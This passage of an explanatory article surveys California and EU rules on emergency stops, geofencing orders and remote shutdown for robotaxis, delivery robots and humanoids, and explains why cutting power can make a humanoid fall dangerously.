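AB 1777 also lets emergency officials send a company a geofencing message, which identifies an area that its cars must leave or not enter (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The company has two minutes to direct its fleet to comply. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) clarifies that this limit applies to issuing the direction, so some cars may take longer to leave.

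The law lets officials send these messages by any commonly available method and doesn't specify how a company should verify the sender, so a convincing fake could clear a district of robotaxis. But officials must first notify the company that they want to use the system, which gives the company a chance to agree with them on a way to verify messages.

A second law, SB 1246, will take effect on 1 July 2028. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) explains that companies will need enough communications capacity for the most remote sessions they may have to run at once. This seems aimed at backlogs like Waymo's in the blackout. Companies will also have to send local technicians to cars that are blocking traffic, and tell affected cities where their cars are during a fleetwide failure.

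A company can be fined up to $10,000 for each autonomous car that blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes. The 30 minutes start when officials ask for a technician, according to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The fine gives companies another reason to make their cars harder to stall.

It is less clear who will be able to stop a car remotely under SB 1246. According to SFCTA's summary, companies would enable "remote vehicle shutdown or movement by emergency officials". Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) analysed a version from before the final amendments, which kept remote control with company staff and required either a manual override or a way for staff to put the car in neutral. With direct access, officials wouldn't have to phone the company, but a thief could take control of cars by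 stealing that access from any police department that had it. Under AB 1777, a company employee has to act on the request and can question a suspicious one.

The committee also worried about the earlier version's broad definition of a fleetwide emergency, because notices about minor incidents might overload emergency officials.

Federal rules are further behind. In July 2026, NHTSA told driverless-car developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews. Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026) mentions a Waymo that blocked an ambulance heading to a shooting in Austin. A federal bill would require a 24-hour hotline and national performance standards, but Legal 500 considers it unlikely to advance this Congress.

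### Europe wants stops to be accessible and controls restricted

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will apply from 20 January 2027, according to NSAI (2024), Ireland's standards authority. It excludes most road vehicles and aircraft, so it matters mainly for humanoids and, probably, delivery robots. It also excludes machines designed specifically for the police or military, which are the machines some people would most like to be able to stop.

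The regulation generally requires an emergency stop that people can see and reach quickly. The stop must work as fast as possible without adding risks, and releasing it must not restart the machine. But makers must also prevent unauthorised use of a mobile machine's controls where necessary, and a remote-controlled machine must respond only to its intended control units.

These requirements can conflict, because anyone who can reach a stop control can use it. The regulation partly resolves this by treating stop controls differently from other controls. For example, when a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls. Delivery robots could follow the same principle by letting anyone stop a robot they can touch, but letting only authorised people restart it, steer it or stop the whole fleet.

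That would still leave companies exposed to pranksters who stop their robots. The regulation requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts that lead to a hazardous situation. A delivery robot stopped safely on the pavement probably isn't one, so the requirement does much more to protect people from hijacked robots than to keep pranksters from stopping a company's robots.

European law's section on emergency stops doesn't apply to a machine's travel. An autonomous machine must instead stay inside a protected zone or be able to detect people, animals and obstacles, and some will need to do both. A remote-controlled machine must stop automatically if it doesn't receive a validation signal within a set time, so it must stop when somebody jams that signal.

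Some autonomous machines may be similarly dependent. Where relevant, they must have a supervisory function that lets a person stop them remotely or send them to a safe position, and they must be unable to operate while it is inactive. If a lost connection counts as "inactive", jamming would stop them too. They would have to stop safely, because the regulation requires that losing power or a network connection not create a hazard.

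Machines must also protect safety-critical software from deliberate corruption and collect evidence of changes to it. A standard for this, prEN 50742, is still under development, according to Nemko, a testing and certification company. Neither this regulation nor the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to preserve a weakness so that the public can stop a robot.

### A stop button can make a humanoid fall

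Standards for industrial robots have long required emergency stops. The OPC Foundation, an industrial software standards body, cites a 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 that requires every robot to have at least one. Cutting the power usually makes a robot arm bolted to the floor safe, but a humanoid needs power to stay upright.

Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, which a vendor wrote, warns that cutting power to a walking humanoid can be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. The physics supports this. A rigid pole of height *L* that topples from upright hits the ground with its top moving at

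√(3*gL*),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a humanoid 1.7 metres tall that fell the same way, the head would be moving at about 7 metres a second, or 25 km/h. Robot dogs fall less far, but Rainbow Robotics warns in a manual that its robot's legs don't lock when the emergency stop cuts the power, so it can still slide or roll on a slope.

A humanoid could crouch or sit before switching off. The Machinery Regulation allows an emergency stop to trigger protective movements like this. But the robot then needs working motors, sensors and balance software to complete the stop, and that software may be what has failed or been hijacked. A separate safety controller might manage the crouch, though it would have to do much more than a switch that cuts the power.

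Humanoids also can't rely on stopping whenever someone comes near. An expert quoted by Tech Briefs said that warehouse robots stay safe by avoiding contact, while a humanoid is useful mainly because it can touch things.

Existing standards don't deal with these problems well. IEEE (2025), an engineering association, found that most were written for robots that are fixed in place or stay upright without active balancing. According to BSI, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around. A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap, but ISO still listed it as a committee draft in June 2026. It covers only industrial settings, so humanoids in shops, homes and streets would need a different standard.
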